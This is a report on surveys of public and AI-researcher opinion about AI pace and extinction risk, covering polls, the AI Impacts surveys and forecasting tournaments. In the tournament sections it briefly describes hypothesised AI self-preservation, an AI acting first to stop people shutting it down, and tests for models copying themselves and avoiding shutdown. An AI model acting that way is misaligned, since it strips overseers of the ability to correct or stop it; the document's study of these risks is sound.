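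In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised anything. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, which may help to explain why the discussion was about how to deploy agents, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

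A company can't conclude from this that opposition fades as people learn more, because the discussions didn't cover the pace of development. Participants considered how offensive a chatbot may be and when an agent should ask permission, but not whether companies should wait before training a more powerful model. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, even the lab's national event on regulation, in October 2025, was limited to a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Someone can become comfortable with software that helps a doctor and still want the next model to come later, so the discussions don't show whether deliberation raises or lowers support for slowing down.

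The October event would be a good template for finding out. It had 202 participants from across the country and a control group of 273 who did not deliberate, which lets researchers separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that month's news. But by the simple formula, a sample of 202 has a margin of error of about seven points, so a modest shift in support for a slowdown could easily go unnoticed. Larger events may become cheaper with online moderators assisted by AI. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether such a moderator can produce some of the same effects as face-to-face discussion. An AI company that used one to find out what people think of AI would have to justify that choice.

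### Can people use AI every day and want it to slow down?

Americans are using AI more, which some take as evidence that they don't really think it is moving too fast. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Yet 64% thought that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 69% thought it would weaken human bonds.

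People can use a chatbot and still sincerely want AI development to slow down, just as a driver who keeps up with traffic at 80 miles an hour can want a lower speed limit. If she slowed down alone, she would be late and the road would be no safer, whereas a limit would slow everyone. Similarly, a worker who gives up her chatbot loses its help and may fall behind a colleague who keeps using one. Her subscription pays for a tiny part of the next model, but cancelling it wouldn't delay the release. She may also want to keep today's chatbot without wanting a stronger one, and a delay would take away nothing she already has.

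Age differences also count against the objection. In the Fox poll from December 2025, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI at least monthly, and they were more likely to favour a slower pace. These are averages for age groups, so they don't prove that the heaviest users are the most cautious.

Heavy use shows that people find AI products worth having, so the polls are not a rejection of AI itself.

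### How uninformed is the public?

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff with the public using mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in panel, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll. One set of questions was about when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

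The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. They parted over the future:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |
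| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that people want a slowdown because they have no idea what AI is. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the analysis left those answers out, which makes the public look better informed than it is. Employees weren't offered "don't know", though they could skip questions. The study was also about abilities and work, so it provides little evidence about whether people understand how a model could escape human control.

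The gap in expectations also doesn't show that the staff are right. They use the most advanced models daily and see what is being developed, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of them stand to gain if it does. The public's forecast has also changed. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

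Even if the staff are right about AI and the public comes to agree with them, people may not want AI to speed up. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that in both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. A public that shared the staff's expectations might therefore worry more about jobs than it does today, though it would also expect more cures. The survey doesn't show which would matter more to people, so a developer has no grounds for assuming that better-informed people would want it to go faster.

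### Jobs or loss of control

When people pick from a list of possible harms, they choose job losses most often. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Becoming dependent on AI for thinking came second, at 56%. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, reports that people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism far more often than about AI acting on its own.

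Loss of control ranks much higher when people rate what the government should do. In the AP-NORC poll, preventing it rated about as high as protecting workers. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster is less likely than a layoff and still want the government to prevent both. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned a film in which robots kill everybody. The question a pollster asks has a good deal of influence on which of these concerns a person mentions, as Zaller would have expected.

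The difference matters to a developer that has finished its safety tests. Good results address the fears of people who worry about losing control of AI, if they trust the company that ran the tests, but not the fears of people worried about their jobs, since a safe and reliable model may replace workers sooner than an erratic one would. Delaying release a few weeks to improve security wouldn't help workers much either. In a CBS News (2026) poll from May, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. People with those doubts were especially likely to expect job losses.

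### Did AI matter in the 2026 midterms?

An election tests an opinion in a way that a poll can't, because a voter who chooses a candidate based on AI has to give up something on other issues. By that test, AI mattered in November but did not decide much. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* that NBC's exit polls found voters were most concerned with economics.

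The clearest sign of AI as an issue in the 2026 election results was opposition to data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, and that large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Much of this opposition may be about electricity bills rather than AI.

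Voters who cared about the pace of AI also had no obvious way to vote on it. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, had noted in March that AI was not yet a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Many people can sincerely want slower development and still care more about grocery prices. The midterms therefore give a company little reason to expect that voters will soon force it to slow down, but they don't show that people are content with the pace, because the election was about other things.

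## How likely do AI researchers think human extinction is?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that week that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

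Other prominent people have given figures too. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might mean something short of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, notes that among AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy estimates 99% and Yann LeCun thinks the probability is effectively zero. These estimates vary so much that anyone can cite a famous person in support of almost any number. Surveys are more informative because they put the same question to a whole group, including people who would not have volunteered an estimate.

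### AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

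The organisers invited these people as leading figures in work on catastrophic risk, not as a cross-section of AI researchers. Few people take up work on catastrophic risk unless they already think the danger is serious. The results also leave out anyone who didn't agree to publication. The organisers acknowledged both problems. Critics added that the invitations favoured one cluster of views even within AI safety.

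The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and it is inaccurate to quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent was thinking mainly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

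### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known estimates from AI researchers in general come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results have been slow to appear. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for newer figures, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that they "should be out soon". That October, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as coming soon. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events, has a question that depends on the 2024 results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), and its creator was still waiting for them in March 2026. The latest results public by then were from October 2023.

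In 2023, AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, offered each $50 and received 2,778 responses, about 15% of those it could reach (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The invitation described the topic only vaguely and didn't mention risk.

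Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. The first asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second came in three versions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the date:

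| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

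In one passage of the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write that the shares for the first three questions are of respondents who answered *more* than 10%. That must be a slip, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median for that question would be above 10%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, the same as in the table's first row. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 65% to 100%, the mean would rise to 23.2%, but the median would stay at 5% because it is the middle answer. Someone can therefore make researchers sound alarmed by quoting the mean, or calm by quoting the median, without misreporting the survey.

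The wording of the question also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked specifically about loss of control gave higher answers than people asked about AI advances in general. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

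The fourth question produced the lowest mean, even though its "extremely bad" category included outcomes other than extinction and respondents were told to assume that very powerful machines would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have led them to assign less to the worst one.

None of these questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, and acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for everyone dying. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind. The common summary that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore too strong, and their estimates for literal extinction may be much lower.

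Seniority made little difference to the responses in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with at least twenty years in their field.

Researchers may have grown more worried since 2023 as AI has become more capable, but earlier surveys suggest that expecting powerful AI sooner does not necessarily lead them to see it as more dangerous. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Only a new survey can show what researchers think after AI's large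 gains in autonomy and hacking ability over the past year.

### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people picked at random from those who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020. It analysed responses from 4,260 of them. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, rather than asking for a probability.

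O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers (about 126 people) named existential risk, their label for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype about AI also came up more often than existential risk, at 5.1%.

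These results depend partly on how the team grouped the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains that it was done by hand and that the categories depended on judgement. Existential risk was counted separately from alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Combined in this way, worries about advanced AI going wrong would slightly outnumber those about malicious use. But combining categories would also raise the totals for other worries, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

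O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, whose dangers come from how people use it. Some answers directly support this conclusion. One respondent was unworried by a rogue superintelligence but worried about how people would use far more stupid AI for their own benefit. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

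### How both results can be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity, and is almost certain that fake videos will disrupt elections within a few years. She could honestly answer 5% when AI Impacts asks her for a probability and misinformation when UCL asks what worries her most. If every researcher were like her, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody named extinction.

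In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control and economic inequality followed, at 71% to 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked below all of them. So the researchers who gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction put misinformation first when they could compare it with other problems. The American public's answers about jobs and loss of control shifted with the question in a similar way.

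Asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show what worries them second most, and they may name a nearer danger over a distant one that would be far worse. Asking for a probability, by contrast, can produce a number from people who may never have considered extinction. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. It takes this as a sign that people preoccupied with AI risk did not inflate the result, which seems right. But the finding also fits Zaller's account of how people answer polls. Someone who has barely thought about extinction might settle on 5% as a round number for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

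The UCL team objects more broadly that such forecasts treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided the researchers are. AI Impacts replies that governments already act on guesses about the future, often unstated ones, and that rough guesses from informed people are better. Both can be right, because a rough estimate can still show that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, even if nobody should rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

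In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of experts said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Depending on the question, the share of experts who count as worried could be 3%, 36%, 47% or 78%. The surveys covered different groups in different years, but differences between the questions probably explain most of that range.

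The UCL answers are the better guide to what researchers would raise unprompted. The team didn't ask how likely extinction was, so a company can't cite the result to show that researchers consider it remote. The AI Impacts answers give a better idea of how many researchers wouldn't call the risk negligible, but the median doesn't show that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

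Researchers were much more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress (5% "much slower"), 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress (16% "much faster"). The difference between the 35% and the 38% could easily be due to chance. In the five national polls from 2026, no more than 8% of Americans wanted faster progress.

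AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown wouldn't let a rival get ahead. Even so, only about a third preferred a slowdown. The result is relevant to an industry-wide agreement on pace, but it doesn't show whether researchers would want one company to hold back alone.

A year later, the UCL team asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten said no and 29% said yes. The answers don't show how many researchers wanted to slow down, because someone content with the current pace could also say no.

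Researchers who worry about AI risk do not necessarily want AI development to slow down. Half of the UCL respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, often described as AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who doubted this to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who expect powerful AI tend to expect both more benefit and more harm from it. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

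Researchers agree more about safety work and regulation than about the likelihood of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they were more optimistic about AI than the public but shared its desire for more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly.

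Researchers gave all of these answers before the incidents and public warnings of autumn 2026, so any differences from this year's public polls may reflect timing as well as who was asked. Some researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 have since seen several years of it and may now feel differently.

### Why the estimates can't be averaged

The table below adds three sources of estimates. Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019. In 2022, Karger and colleagues compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a more recent survey, in which organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a version of the first AI Impacts question.

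| Population | Event | Time span | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, if development is "unimpeded" | No limit | In the 40–60% band | 50.5% |
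| 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Greatest worry about AI; 3.4% named existential risk | No limit | Not asked | Not asked |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 (same survey) | The same, through human inability to control AI | No limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 (same survey) | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
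| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 (same survey) | "Extremely bad" impact, assuming AI surpasses humans at every task | Long run | 5% | 9% |
| AI researchers, 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | "Extremely bad" impact, assuming the same | Long run | 2% | Not given |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 (Karger and colleagues) | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | Not given |
| AI experts, 2022 (same study) | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% | Not given |
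| 15 general experts on existential risk, 2022 (same study) | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 4.75% | Not given |

A few rows can be compared because their questions were the same or nearly the same. Karger and colleagues asked all their groups about the same event and date, and the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Harvard audience and the AI Impacts researchers answered similar questions, but the audience's median was about ten times as high. This may be partly because the audience had chosen to attend an event about this risk. The added condition, the answer format and the gap of more than two years may also have contributed.

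Most other pairs of rows describe different events. Suppose one person gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2036, a 3% chance of causing it by 2100, a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and a 20% chance of causing either one eventually. The average of her four answers is 8.5%, which isn't her probability for any of them. If four surveys had each asked her one of these questions, their results would appear to conflict even though her beliefs are consistent. Averaging rows from the table would mix differences like these with real disagreement, and the result would also depend on how many surveys of each kind were run.

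Converting the figures to a common date requires knowing when people expect the danger. Hubinger's lower limit is roughly a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade. If the risk stayed at 10% in every later decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. If the danger lay entirely in the coming decade, because by its end people would either have learned to control very powerful AI or have died, the chance by 2100 would still be 10%. The surveys rarely ask how people expect the risk to change over time.

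Every question in the table covers AI in general, or all dangers to humanity, usually over many decades. None covers extinction caused by a developer's next model, which is the event that matters most when the developer is deciding about that model. A researcher who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity might think that one more model, or a six-week delay, would barely change that risk, while another who says 2% might think that nearly all of the risk depends on what a handful of companies do in the next year.

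## How reliable are expert estimates of extinction risk?

Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction risk the way they can check a weather forecast. If a forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on hundreds of days, anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Extinction can happen only once, and no one would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. An AI specialist's 3% estimate of extinction implies a 97% chance of survival, and a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate implies 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecaster by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

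Forecasters have no past cases to work from, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they have no standard method of calculation either. Each estimate comes from one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. Because researchers can't check these estimates against outcomes, they have instead tested how well the same forecasters predict events that can be checked, and whether those forecasters keep their estimates after a long argument with someone who disagrees.

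### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About 30 of the specialists worked on AI. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them after working in teams. They could win prizes for good explanations.

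Paying people for accuracy about 2100 is impractical, so the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer their predictions were. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed the method for questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way. There is some evidence that people who do well at it also make good short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they also make good forecasts about 2100.

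The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as causing a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
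| Catastrophe, 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The specialists' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, which suggests that the two groups disagree partly about timing. Timing can't be their only disagreement, because a gap remained when the institute asked them, in a questionnaire after the tournament, to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

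Teams that gave low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would fight back. Teams with higher forecasts answered that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, could use anything from engineered viruses to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

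Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

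The format may be partly to blame. In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants complained about slow, mostly anonymous comment threads, and one wished for calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Readers there also noted that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, and specialists who belong to the same social circle may share its mistakes.

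Reciprocal scores measure how well people predict others' answers. Within both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower risks. For extinction by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% and the top fifth of AI specialists gave 0.24%, though the specialist figure comes from five people. Superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many of them had spent years discussing forecasts. Knowing colleagues' views is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction.

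### Eight more weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were worried specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, talking on video calls and looking for the source of the dispute. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse with no recovery) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, not anything the sceptics had said.

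Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure. Both also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

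The participants also looked for a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would reduce their disagreement. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between their views. The sceptics said that demonstrations would do more than theory to change their minds, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the incidents of 2026.

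People disagree more about the size of the risk than about what to do about it. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk should lead to the same policy. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

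### Did the better forecasters see more danger?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The institute based this comparison on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

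On AI itself, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters had expected less. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
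| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results do not establish that the specialists' 3% for extinction is also the better estimate. They are close to being one result, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. On green technology, the forecasts erred in the other direction, by expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters were more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI because they expected slower change, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

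Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules would also predict human survival every year, including any year in which humanity went extinct.

### AI has kept arriving early

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

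These are predictions about what a panel will agree on, and the panel may agree only after the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction before. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its launch announcement for the panel, include thanks for revising its account of an earlier question that had asked people to predict others' judgments.

Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040 more than experts had. On a ten-point scale, their average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which left the two groups close together. The question wasn't about extinction, but the result does show that several months of news can change the views of people who weren't persuaded by months of argument.

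Expert forecasts may still be lagging behind AI progress. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

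Experts also seem to expect AI to solve major mathematical problems sooner than they did before. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help, and the combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since the 2023 question required AI to solve the problem alone.

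Forecasters sometimes overcorrect. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks well-known forecasters, found that only one of them moved his date closer during 2025, while everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but dates that move later one year and earlier the next are probably influenced partly by the latest product releases.

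A record of underestimating AI should raise estimates of extinction risk less than one might think, because people can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will cause extinction, or wrong in either direction. When the superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1%, which was still below the 2% that the specialists had given without that assumption. In the June update, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

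### Who answered the big survey, and who paid for it

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 has far more respondents than the tournament, but about 85% of the researchers it reached didn't reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. Grace and colleagues checked for this nonresponse bias using public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Neither gap should matter much, because industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate of extinction risk and heavily cited researchers answered much like the rest. Only about one respondent in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have made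 up most of the sample.

But a public profile doesn't show what a person thinks about extinction. Among those who answered the most widely assigned version of the question, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The true share would be 7% if none of the people who didn't reply would have given that answer, and 92% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 31%. For it to be 10%, they would need to have been eight times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk.

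The survey randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question, so fewer people answered each one. This adds noise to the results but does not bias them. The mean of 19.4% from the group of 661 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. In 2022, only 162 people answered the same question, and the margin was about four points. The tournament had only 29 AI specialists.

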